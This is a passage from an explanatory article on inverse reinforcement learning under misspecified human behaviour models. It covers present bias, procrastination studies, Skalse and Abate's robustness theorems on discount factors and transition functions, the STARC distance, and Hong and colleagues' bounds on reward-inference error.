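Here $U$ is the reward, $d$ is the delay before the action, and $a'$ is what the person expects to do next. A *Naive* person expects to judge that next choice as they do now, at delay $d+1$, while a *Sophisticated* person knows they will judge it as immediate, at delay 0.

Alice finishes six days earlier if she is Sophisticated than if she is Naive, even if she cares just as much about the task and discounts just as steeply. If she is Naive, each day she expects to work the next day, and she finishes on day nine. If she is Sophisticated, she reasons backwards from the deadline. She would work on day nine if she had to. Working immediately is worth 0.30 to her, and waiting one or two days is worth 0.37 or 0.32, so she would wait on days eight and seven. Waiting three days is worth only 0.27,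 so she would work on day six if she got that far. By the same reasoning, she works on day three.

Evans and colleagues tested their method on imaginary people choosing where to eat. One person takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop and eats doughnuts instead. The model infers either that the person's choices are very noisy or that the person is Naive and prefers the café, but not by enough to resist doughnuts when they are close. Another person reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. This person could be Sophisticated and avoiding temptation. If a noodle shop along the route is closed, the person could also have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

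In a third case, a person eats doughnuts on two trips out of three and takes the long way to the café on the other. The model gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that they prefer doughnuts.

People drew conclusions similar to the model's. The 120 subjects who had already seen two trips suggesting a preference for the café rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Another 71 subjects saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's top three, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation. In the case with three trips, 54% of 50 subjects thought the person preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. However, the reported margin of error was 7 points, so the subjects may have been evenly split.

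Because the diners are imaginary, these answers can't be checked against true preferences. In the experiments, the model's inferences roughly matched people's judgments about simple, familiar situations. If people misunderstand how temptation works, a model that matches their judgments will be wrong too, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority. The analyst also has to think of each bias and write it in by hand, although some work, including *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019), has explored learning the bias from data.

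### The cost of assuming noisy rationality

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people so that the true reward function would be known. They started from the standard calculation of an optimal policy and changed one part at a time. For instance, some simulated people were too optimistic about their chances, and others looked only a few steps ahead. A learner observed up to 30 steps of a person's behaviour in a small random decision problem and inferred which of 64 reward functions the person had. Its score was the log-loss on the true one. A learner that ignores the behaviour and gives all 64 equal probability scores $\ln64=4.16$.

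Learners that treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than that. For example, a learner that gives the true reward function a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9. The harm from using the wrong model was far larger than the differences between biases when the learner had the right model. In one example on a grid, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a second reward is too far away to see. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

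For every bias except a distorted view of gains and losses, there was some strength at which a learner that knew the bias inferred the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. For example, a rational customer always buys coffee, whether coffee is better than tea by 1 unit or by 2. A Boltzmann-rational customer with $\beta=1$ buys it 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so a learner that knows $\beta$ can tell the two cases apart.

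The same thing happened in a simulated driving task with four possible weights on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their weight, and the learner's log-loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for a uniform guess. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake if their weight on speed was high enough, and the learner's log-loss for these drivers was 0.690.

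*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to people who are still finding out what they like. It considers a person whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero. An observer can do almost as well as that person by copying their previous choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much better the best option is, however long the record, because a person who has settled on coffee behaves the same way whether it is slightly or much better than the alternatives. If the person's choices instead settle into a Boltzmann pattern, the observer can use the person's remaining mistakes to work out how far apart the options are, but must also know $\beta$ and the total of the rewards.

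Chan and colleagues also found that the learner's model of the bias didn't need to be exact to be useful. The learner often inferred goals better by assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength than by assuming Boltzmann-rationality. The same was often true when it mistook either of two biases for the other: ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and discounting the future too steeply. This is encouraging for anyone writing biases by hand, but the simulated people had one bias each, while real people have several at once, and most of the problems were tiny. Chan and colleagues add that a learner needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

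### Would richer data expose the wrong model?

In these examples, observing more of the person's life would sometimes reveal the learner's mistake. Suppose that a short cut to the goal appears during the 99 dull days. The enjoyment model predicts that the person will carry on with the dull task. If it gives a 1% chance that the person takes the short cut and the goal model gives 94%, seeing the person take it once multiplies the odds in favour of the goal model by 94.

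*Procrastination in the Field* (Martinez, Meier and Sprenger, 2017) studied about 22,000 low-income tax filers in the United States. As the deadline approached, their behaviour departed from the predictions of exponential discounting. The 2023 version of the paper reports a stronger test. When the 2008 Stimulus Act changed filers' incentives, a model with *present bias*, an extra preference for whatever is immediate, also predicted their responses better than a model without it, which predicted them inaccurately.

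But more data of the same kind may not help. Heidhues and Strack (2021) point out in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* that a person may put off a task because tomorrow might be a better day for it. Alice could be waiting for a free evening, a possibility that both of Steinhardt and Evans's models exclude by fixing the cost of work at 1. Heidhues and Strack let the payoff from doing the task vary randomly from day to day and assume the analyst knows the exact chance of completion on each day. They prove that if this chance never falls as the deadline approaches, the data are consistent with any degree of present bias, including none. This holds whether the person fully foresees their bias or doesn't foresee it at all.

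In one example, two people have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias. The other values everything after today at 80% of what it would otherwise be worth, and faces a different distribution of costs. On any given day, if neither has paid yet, their chances of paying that day differ by less than half a percentage point.

Analysts usually estimate present bias by assuming a distribution for the daily payoffs, and that assumption determines the estimate. Heidhues and Strack simulated a person with no present bias, whose correct factor is 1, and fitted four standard distributions, none of which was the true one. The estimated factors ranged from 0.56 to 0.82, even though the analyst knew the true mean and variance of the payoffs. The fit was so close that the problem would have been hard to detect in noisy data. In a variant where the true factor was 0.9, the estimates eventually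 moved further from the truth as the number of days grew.

Other data would help, such as how much the person would pay each day to keep the option of doing the task later. But in the example with no present bias, five days of such data were consistent with any factor between 0.82 and 1.28. Twenty days gave a close estimate, provided the analyst already knew the person's long-run discount rate.

Several explanations can fit the same record of procrastination. In *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, Chebolu and Dayan (2024) examined the records of 173 students in a university course who had a semester to take part in seven hours of psychology experiments. Simulated students finished late if they discounted a reward that came at the end of the semester, if they discounted future effort more steeply than future reward, or if they were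 perfectly patient and waited for interesting experiments. Chebolu and Dayan compared the simulations with the records only by their general shape, so they can't say how common each type is. To distinguish the explanations, they suggest giving the reward immediately and making all the experiments equally dull. The distinction matters because a student waiting for something interesting needs no help to stop procrastinating.

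Knowing the right type of bias doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a person who can buy a gym membership, then exercise, then enjoy the benefits. An extra set of rewards, added here for comparison, shows the difficulty:

| | Buying | Exercising | Benefits |
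|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Likes having a membership | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Both people are Naive with $k=1$, and going home is worth 0 to each. At the gym, exercising is worth $-16+\frac{30}{2}=-1$ to the person who wants to be fit, and also $-1$ to the other. At the start, buying is worth $-1-\frac{16}{2}+\frac{30}{3}=1$ to the person who wants to be fit, who plans to exercise, and also 1 to the other, who plans to go home. With the same amount of Boltzmann noise, they behave identically, so we can't distinguish them however many records we have from this gym. Yet without discounting, exercising is worth 14 to the person who wants to be fit and $-1$ to the other.

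Skalse and Abate prove that hyperbolic discounting causes this kind of ambiguity in nearly every decision problem of limited length. Observing the person in a different situation can reduce it. If the gym offered a class that members had to book a day ahead and couldn't cancel, only the person who wants to be fit would book it.

Steinhardt and Evans doubt that even unlimited data from every possible situation would be enough to infer a person's goals. They describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. He may be in denial about the harm, or convinced that he would start again anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a huge range of situations, but it could still be false, and an assistant that acted on it might offer him cigarettes. People who judge that Bob doesn't really value smoking rely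 on what they know about addiction, which is hard to write down as a formal assumption.

One proposal is to give more weight to choices that people make after reflection, such as after taking advice or trying the alternatives. If those choices reveal what people value, a learner only needs to predict them. Steinhardt and Evans think it is hard to turn this into a practical and safe algorithm. Someone would also have to decide how much reflection is enough, since Bob, for example, may have thought about smoking for years.

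## Which errors in the behavioural model leave the inferred reward intact

Nobody can write every human bias into a model by hand, so any behavioural model used in IRL will be wrong in some respects. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which errors are harmless for each of the three standard models.

In their framework, a person with the true reward function $R^*$ acts according to some behavioural model $g$, so the learner observes the policy $g(R^*)$. The learner assumes a model $f$ and, with unlimited data, settles on a reward function $R_h$ that would produce the same policy under $f$:

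$$f(R_h)=g(R^*).$$

Any difference between $f$ and $g$ counts as an error in the model, including one in the Boltzmann model's *temperature parameter* $\beta$, the discount factor or the transition function.

Usually many reward functions satisfy this equation, and the learner might return any of them. An error in the model is therefore harmless only if all of them are equivalent to $R^*$. Equivalence could mean having the same optimal policies, which is enough for someone who can compute an optimal policy. A stricter standard is that the two reward functions rank all policies the same way. This matters if nobody can find an optimal policy and the choice is between imperfect ones.

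Writing $\equiv$ for the chosen standard, $f$ is *robust* to misspecification with $g$ if

$$f(R_1)=g(R_2)\ \Rightarrow\ R_1\equiv R_2$$

for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$. The definition also requires $f$ to identify the reward function up to equivalence when $f$ is correct. And every policy that $g$ can produce must be one that $f$ can produce, since otherwise the learner might see behaviour that no reward function explains.

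### Changes that behaviour can't reveal

Some changes to a reward function make no difference to what a person should do. *Potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, moves reward through time. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state and sets

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Someone gains an extra $100\gamma$ when entering a state with a potential of 100 and loses 100 when leaving it one step later. Discounted by $\gamma$, the loss is worth $-100\gamma$ at the time of entry, so it cancels the gain.

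*S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its expected reward the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_1(s,a,s')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big].$$

For a bet on a fair coin, this could mean adding 100 to the reward for heads and subtracting 100 from the reward for tails.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the order of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions order all policies the same way if and only if some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

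Shaping and redistribution don't affect Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policies, but every other change to the reward does. A learner that correctly assumes either model therefore recovers the order of policies exactly.

The theorem also gives a general test for harmless errors. If $f$ identifies the reward function up to equivalence, then $f$ is robust to $g$ if and only if $g(R)=f(t(R))$ for some function $t$ that turns each reward function into an equivalent one. This means the person must act as the assumed model predicts someone with equivalent preferences would.

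### What the three standard models tolerate

If the aim is to recover the whole order of policies, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong temperature parameter $\beta$. A learner that assumes the wrong $\beta$ misjudges how much better coffee is than tea, but still ranks them correctly. The true $\beta$ can even depend on what the person wants. The only error the maximum causal entropy model tolerates is a wrong entropy weight $\alpha$.

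If the inferred reward only has to give the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model can be wrong in many more ways. The person must take every action with positive probability, and the most likely actions in each state must be exactly the optimal ones. The probabilities are otherwise unrestricted.

Suppose that coffee is worth 10 to a customer, tea 9 and sour milk −10. The customer buys coffee 90% of the time and, through carelessness, buys each of the others 5% of the time. A Boltzmann learner with $\beta=1$ infers that coffee is better than either alternative by $\ln 18\approx2.9$. It correctly recommends coffee but assigns tea and sour milk the same reward.

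The condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so the guarantee fails if the person's most likely action is a mistake in even one state. Many of the biases in the previous section cause such mistakes. Alice relaxes on eight days when she would do better to work, and the customer who prefers tea usually picks up coffee out of habit.

A maximum causal entropy agent can also break the condition. In the earlier example of the two roads, suppose the single café is worth 1.2 instead of 1. The maximum causal entropy traveller still takes the road to the two lesser cafés 61% of the time, so a Boltzmann learner would conclude that this road is better.

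The optimality model tolerates no error. Any deviation from optimal behaviour looks like a difference in what the person wants, so an occasional mistaken purchase of tea makes a coffee drinker seem indifferent between the two. Even when the model is correct, it can't recover the order of policies, because a customer who always buys coffee never shows whether they prefer tea to sour milk.

The Boltzmann model can tolerate some error because it also responds to how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, which doesn't affect the order of their preferences. In their longer 2024 treatment, Skalse and Abate argue that other realistic models should tolerate similar errors. They prove that a continuous behavioural model whose output never changes when the reward is scaled must produce the same policy for every reward. Any useful continuous model must therefore respond to the scale of at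 least some rewards, which leaves room for a harmless error about scale.

None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition function. The 2023 paper proves this for exact equivalence, which counts any change in the order of policies as a failure. Skalse and Abate thought at the time that a discount factor close to the true one would presumably lead to a similar order of policies, but their next paper found that it does not always do so.

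### Measuring the error in a reward function

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) needed a distance between reward functions to distinguish small errors from large ones. Euclidean distance is a poor choice because it places someone who values coffee at 200 and tea at 100 far from someone who values them at 2 and 1, even though they have the same preferences. It can also place two people who disagree about which drink is better very close together if neither cares much.

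They used the *STARC distance*, which Skalse and colleagues had introduced in 2023. Let $c(R)$ be the smallest reward function, by Euclidean length, that shaping and redistribution can turn $R$ into. Dividing by its length removes differences of scale, and the distance is half of the remaining gap:

$$d(R_1,R_2)=\frac12\left\|\frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|}\right\|.$$

If $c(R)$ is zero, the person is indifferent between all policies, and zero replaces the corresponding fraction.

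Suppose a customer chooses the same way each day between coffee, tea and juice, worth 2, 1 and 0. Here $c(R)$ is the reward minus its average, which gives 1, 0 and −1. Adding 10 to every value, or multiplying every value by 10, gives a reward function at distance 0 from the original. Swapping the values of tea and juice gives a distance of 0.5, and reversing the ranking gives 1, the maximum.

By the formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, and a right angle gives 0.71. Skalse and Abate nevertheless describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning that the two reward functions are almost unrelated. A distance of 0.5 is still a large error, equal to the distance between any reward function that expresses a preference and one that expresses none.

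The main argument for this measure is that it limits how much a person can lose. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under $R_1$. If $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ costs someone with reward function $R_1$ at most

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. A matching lower bound shows that a large distance always allows a large loss for some pair of policies. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The older EPIC distance, which Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, lacks both, and can put reward functions that differ only by redistribution almost as far apart as possible.

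A model is *$\epsilon$-robust* to an error if every reward function that fits the behaviour under the model is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are $\epsilon$-robust to an error if and only if every agent acts as the model predicts for an agent whose reward function is within $\epsilon$ of their own.

That is hard to satisfy because the guarantee has to cover everyone, and the same bias can matter a lot for one person and hardly at all for another. Suppose customers follow the Boltzmann model, except that habit makes them choose as if coffee were worth 0.2 more than it is. For a customer with values of 2, 1 and 0, the learner infers 2.2, 1 and 0, which is a distance of only 0.026 from the truth. For a customer with values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, it infers 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, which is a distance of 0.71.

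Under the exact definition, a learner with a wrong model never has a guarantee that a learner with the right model lacks. Skalse and Abate show that it can have one when error is measured by distance, though the right model's error is at most twice as large. Suppose two reward functions a distance of $2\epsilon$ apart produce the same behaviour. A learner with the right model may return either, so its error may be $2\epsilon$, while a wrong model may happen to lead to a reward function halfway between them, at a distance of $\epsilon$ from each.

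### Small changes in behaviour

A model that predicts behaviour almost perfectly is guaranteed to yield an almost correct reward only if reward functions that are far apart always produce noticeably different policies. Otherwise, a slight change in someone's behaviour could make them look like a person with very different preferences.

No continuous behavioural model meets this condition. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any such model, there are reward functions at the maximum distance of 1 whose policies are arbitrarily similar. The theorem covers the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. The result also matters when the model is correct, because a learner with limited data can only estimate the policy.

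The proof uses people who are nearly indifferent between their options. With $\beta=1$, a customer who values coffee 0.01 more than tea buys coffee 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference buys it 49.75% of the time. A bias that shifts purchases by half a percentage point is enough to make one customer look like the other.

Skalse and Abate concede that this example alone is not too worrying, since few people are almost indifferent to everything. Considering only reward functions above a certain size doesn't help, because a large reward function can still encode a tiny preference, such as one that values coffee at 100.01 and tea at 100. In problems with more than one state, potential shaping can also increase the size of a reward function without changing behaviour.

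Limiting the size of $c(R)$ would work better, because $c(R)$ leaves out these irrelevant additions. The size needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. If coffee, tea and juice have values of 10, 0 and −10, a customer buys coffee 99.995% of the time, and swapping the values of tea and juice barely changes the customer's choices. With both limits in place, a small enough change in a Boltzmann-rational policy can cause only a small error in the inferred reward. The analyst then has to know roughly how strong people's preferences are relative to the noise in their choices.

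The theorem is also less serious than it sounds for the customer with a preference of 0.01, who loses only 0.01 from getting the wrong drink. STARC counts this as the worst possible error because it measures the loss relative to the most the customer could lose.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

Errors about the discount factor can matter even when a person has strong preferences. Suppose someone can either decline a loan or take it. Declining is worth 5 to them, and taking it brings one reward now and another next year. The person's discount factor is 0.98 per year and they nearly always decline, but the learner assumes 0.99. The table shows two reward functions that the learner might infer.

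| | Declining | Loan, now | Loan, next year | Value of loan at 0.99 | Value of loan at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the money | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Values the money | 5 | 990 | −1,000 | 0 | 10 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the loan is worth $990-0.99\times1{,}000=0$ under either reward function. Declining is better by 5 under both, so they fit the behaviour equally well. At the person's true discount factor, however, the loan is worth 10 under the second function, twice as much as declining. A learner that returned the second function would recommend taking a loan that the person consistently turns down.

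The two reward functions differ by potential shaping, with a potential of 1,000 on the state of having the loan. Skalse and Abate use a three-state example with this structure to show why a close guess doesn't help. Shaping with potential $x$ is invisible at discount factor $\gamma_1$, but at $\gamma_2$ it leaves a remainder of

$$\gamma_1x-\gamma_2x=(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,x.$$

With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the remainder is 0.01 times the potential, or 10 units of reward for a potential of 1,000. Halving the gap between the discount factors halves the remainder, but potentials have no upper limit, so the remainder can outweigh everything else in the reward function however close the two discount factors are.

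A cap on rewards wouldn't prevent this either, because dividing every number in the table by 1,000 leaves no reward larger than 1 and doesn't change the conclusions.

Their theorem applies whenever people's actions influence what happens next and shaping the reward with the assumed discount factor doesn't change the behaviour the model predicts. Under these conditions, if the learner's discount factor differs even slightly from the person's, the model is not $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5. The theorem applies to all three standard models, and Skalse and Abate expect it to apply to any model with exponential discounting. A better account of people's mistakes would therefore not remove the problem by itself.

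Comparing the reward functions at the learner's discount factor doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and observes one of two people who both discount at 0.98. One is indifferent to money, and the other cares about the money from an investment that costs 980 now and returns 1,000 next year. At 0.98 the investment has a net value of zero, so the two behave identically and the learner can't tell them apart, but at 0.99 it is worth 10. The theorem's proof uses two such people whose reward functions are complete opposites at the learner's discount factor, so any inferred reward function is at least 0.5 away from at least one of them.

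Researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily, and it is hard to work out which one a person used. Skalse and Abate cite a 2009 meta-analysis by Marco Percoco and Peter Nijkamp as evidence that estimates of people's discount factors vary widely. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting, though the gym example in the previous section shows that it creates its own ambiguities.

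### A slightly wrong transition function

Wrong beliefs about the consequences of actions cause the same problem, here through the redistribution of reward between outcomes. Suppose the model assumes that an action leads to one of two outcomes, each with probability 0.50. Adding 1,000 to the reward for the first outcome and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the second then leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. If the first outcome really has a probability of 0.51, the same change adds 20 to the expected reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the model again fails to be $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5, even if the assumed and true probabilities differ only slightly for a single action in a single state.

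They also describe a grid on which an agent can move up, down, left or right. On a slippery grid, a step to the right lands on the square to the right or on one of the two squares diagonally to the right, with equal probability, and the other steps work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, a step to the right has an expected reward of 1 under both functions, since $(-1+2+2)/3=1$. On a dry grid, where diagonal moves never happen, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

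This example also shows that a correct model isn't enough if the inferred reward will be used in a different setting. A learner could know exactly how slippery the first grid is and still be unable to tell which way the agent would want to go on a dry one. In the longer treatment, Skalse and Abate prove that, however much data the learner has, every policy is compatible with reward functions whose distance from each other in the new setting is 1 or arbitrarily close to it. The same is true if only the discount factor changes, but changing only the agent's starting state does no harm.

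### Choosing among the rewards that fit

All of these results describe the worst case. A model counts as failing if even one reward function that fits the behaviour is far from the true one, although a real learner might never choose that function.

If the learner is wrong about discounting or transitions, there is always a reward function that fits the behaviour and remains a good choice as long as the person's situation stays the same. Under the Boltzmann model, the learner can reward each action according to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, shifted so that the most common action in each state gets zero. This reward function fits the behaviour under any assumed discount factor and transition function. If the person really is Boltzmann-rational, it also ranks policies exactly as the true reward function does, because the two differ only by shaping, redistribution and scale.

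However, such a reward function amounts to little more than an instruction to do what this person does. It gives the loan a single negative number, which doesn't show whether the person dislikes borrowing or only the terms. If the bank then offered 1,000 now in return for 990 next year, someone who values the money would accept, but the inferred reward gives no reason to change the advice. The learner has avoided the theorem by giving up the main reason for inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour.

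Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the reward functions that the learner considers. The negative result would no longer hold if the restricted set contained no two reward functions that look the same under one discount factor and very different under another. Even if the true reward function belongs to the restricted set with only 95% probability, robustness on that set gives a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, provided the learner returns a member of the set whenever one fits.

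The learner no longer assumes realizability for how people behave, but it must assume it for what they want, because the restricted set has to contain the true reward function. That assumption may be a poor one. A preference for simple reward functions would favour the person who is indifferent to money, yet many people take out loans, study for exams or save for retirement. Each of these decisions involves a large loss and a large gain that occur at different times and nearly cancel. Excluding them would remove many of the decisions for which patience matters.

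In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate give an extreme example of a restriction that works. If only one transition in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount factor may still leave the inferred optimal policies correct, but only because the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

A more common restriction is to let rewards depend only on the state and the action. This rules out redistribution by itself, but not when combined with shaping. The learner still can't detect a change of the form

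$$R_2(s,a)=R_1(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\Phi(s')\big]-\Phi(s),$$

and the expectation depends on the transition function. With $\gamma=0.99$, a potential of 1,000 on one outcome and an error of 0.01 in its probability, the remainder is 9.9.

Stronger assumptions can give more encouraging results. Joey Hong and colleagues, for example, assume that a single reward function fits the data best, and they measure errors by Euclidean distance.

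Skalse and Abate also call for algorithms that withstand misspecification, and cite one that Luca Viano and colleagues proposed in 2021 to reduce the effect of wrong transition probabilities. No algorithm can use behaviour alone to distinguish people who behave identically, so any improvement must come from extra assumptions or a better choice among the reward functions that fit.

They also suggest combining observed behaviour with other kinds of data, as Borja Ibarz and colleagues did in 2018 to teach agents to play Atari games from both demonstrations and human preferences. In the loan case, asking the person about different terms would be enough to show whether they value the money.

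## When a better human model guarantees a better reward estimate

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives conditions under which a small error in the human model guarantees a small error in the inferred reward. This result is more hopeful than Skalse and Abate's theorems, which suggest that improving a model of human behaviour may achieve little, because a model can be almost right and still lead to a badly wrong reward.

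In this set-up, the learner is given the form of the reward function but must infer its parameters $\theta$, such as how much a goal is worth. A person with parameters $\theta$ acts according to $\pi^*(a\mid s;\theta)$, while the learner models that person's behavior as $\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$. The learner's maximum likelihood estimate is $\tilde\theta$ and the true value is $\theta^*$. The error in the human model is the KL divergence between $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$, and the error in the reward estimate is the squared distance between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$.

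### A tiny difference in behaviour

Their negative result concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any assumed model, any dataset and any $\varepsilon>0$, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour stays within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ of the model, in every state and for every reward, but for whom

$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2>\tfrac12\sup_{\theta,\theta'}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2.$$

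The squared error is more than half of the largest possible. (If the estimate falls in the middle of an interval of possible values, the fraction should be a quarter, because nothing in the interval is more than half its width away.)

The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the actions in the dataset. Suppose a learner assumes that people's thermostat settings follow a normal distribution around a preferred temperature between 15°C and 25°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C. Ten recorded settings average 24°C, so the learner infers a preference for 24°C. Now suppose people do follow this model, except that for someone who prefers 16°C, the probability density rises to 0.4, just above the peak of the bell curve, in an interval a millionth of a degree wide around each recorded setting.

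The ten intervals have a combined probability of four in a million, so the KL divergence from the model is only about 0.0001. But maximum likelihood depends only on the density at the recorded settings. An analyst who knew about the intervals would infer a preference for 16°C from the same data, so the learner's error is 8°C.

The theorem requires every recorded action to be the person's most likely one, which is meant to exclude unlucky datasets. With continuous actions, this requirement can still allow very unlikely datasets. The person in the example would choose a setting inside one of the intervals about four times in a million, and would essentially never make ten such choices. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to arise in practice.

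### A bound on the error

Their positive result needs an assumption about how behaviour depends on the reward. A policy is *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters if there is a constant $c>0$ such that, for every state and action, the function

$$\log\pi(a\mid s;\theta)+\frac c2\|\theta\|^2$$

is concave in $\theta$. In other words, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$ as the parameters change. If both policies have this property, the theorem states that

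$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\le\frac2c\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

where the average on the right is over the states that the person visits.

With unlimited data, the proof is short and needs the property only for the assumed model. Let $L(\theta)$ be that model's expected log-loss. The estimate $\tilde\theta$ minimises $L$, and $L$ curves upwards at a rate of at least $c$, so

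$$\frac c2\|\theta^*-\tilde\theta\|^2\le L(\theta^*)-L(\tilde\theta).$$

Expected log-loss and KL divergence differ only by a constant, so the right-hand side is the divergence at $\theta^*$ minus the divergence at $\tilde\theta$. A divergence is never negative, so dropping the one at $\tilde\theta$ gives the bound. The published proof for finite data is less secure because it drops a term by treating it as a KL divergence. The actions in that term come from a different parameter than a KL divergence requires, so the term could be negative.

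The customer from the previous section, whose habit makes coffee seem worth 0.2 more than it is, gives a numerical example. Let $\theta$ be how much more coffee is worth than tea, with a true value of 1, and let the learner assume the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$. At the true value, the model predicts coffee on 73.1% of visits, but the customer buys it on 76.9%, a KL divergence of 0.0037. The curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of coffee. If the learner knows that $\theta$ lies between $-2$ and 2, the smallest curvature is $c=0.105$, and the bound on the squared error is

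$$\frac{2}{0.105}\times0.0037\approx0.070.$$

The error can therefore be at most about 0.26, and the actual error is 0.2. If the learner knows only that $\theta$ lies between $-5$ and 5, $c$ falls to 0.0066 and the bound allows an error of 1.05, which is enough to reverse the customer's estimated preference.

Hong and colleagues conclude that under these assumptions, refining the human model steadily improves the inferred reward. The theorem supports only the slightly weaker claim that refining the model lowers the upper bound on the error. Suppose a model predicts the customer's drinks perfectly but is badly wrong about which till they use. Replacing it with a model that predicts the till correctly but leaves out the habit reduces the divergence but makes the inferred reward worse.

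### What log-concavity excludes

Hong and colleagues illustrate log-concavity with a choice between ice cream flavors. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never make them prefer vanilla. More generally, once an action starts to become less likely as a parameter rises, it can't become more likely again. Strong log-concavity also requires choices to keep responding to changes in the reward. Someone who values chocolate 20 units more than vanilla almost always picks chocolate, and raising the difference to 21 changes almost nothing, so $c$ shrinks as the range of possible rewards widens.

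Their counterexample is an agent in the centre of a 3×3 grid that goes up with probability proportional to $\exp(\max(\theta,10-\theta))$. An agent might act this way if going up led to a choice between one goal worth $\theta$ and another worth $10-\theta$. If the only alternative is worth 6, the agent goes up 95% of the time when $\theta=1$, 27% when $\theta=5$, and 95% again when $\theta=9$. A learner that sees the agent go up can't tell whether $\theta$ is 1 or 9, so even a slight error in the model could move the estimate from one to the other.

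In this example, it would help to see which goal the agent reaches. Under the maximum causal entropy model with $\alpha=1$, the log-probability of going up and then choosing the goal worth $\theta$ is $\theta-\log(e^\theta+e^{10-\theta}+e^6)$, which is concave. More generally, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the reward is linear in its parameters, the model's expected log-loss over whole trajectories is convex, even when the demonstrator doesn't follow the model. With limited data and random transitions, maximum likelihood can lose this convexity. A related method, which picks the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best policy, remains convex.

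The bound needs more than convexity, because a convex loss can still be flat in some directions. Changing the reward in a flat direction doesn't affect the predicted behaviour.

### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues also tested whether reward errors stay small under more natural biases. In three 8×4 gridworlds, an agent could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner was given everything about the reward except the goal's value, which it chose from 64 values between 1 and 4. It modeled the agent as noisily optimal.

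Each simulated agent had one of two biases. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, so they took dangerous routes to the goal. Others discounted the future too steeply, so they settled for the waypoint. As either bias grew, their behaviour diverged further from the learner's model and the reward error increased. However, small divergences came with small errors in all three grids.

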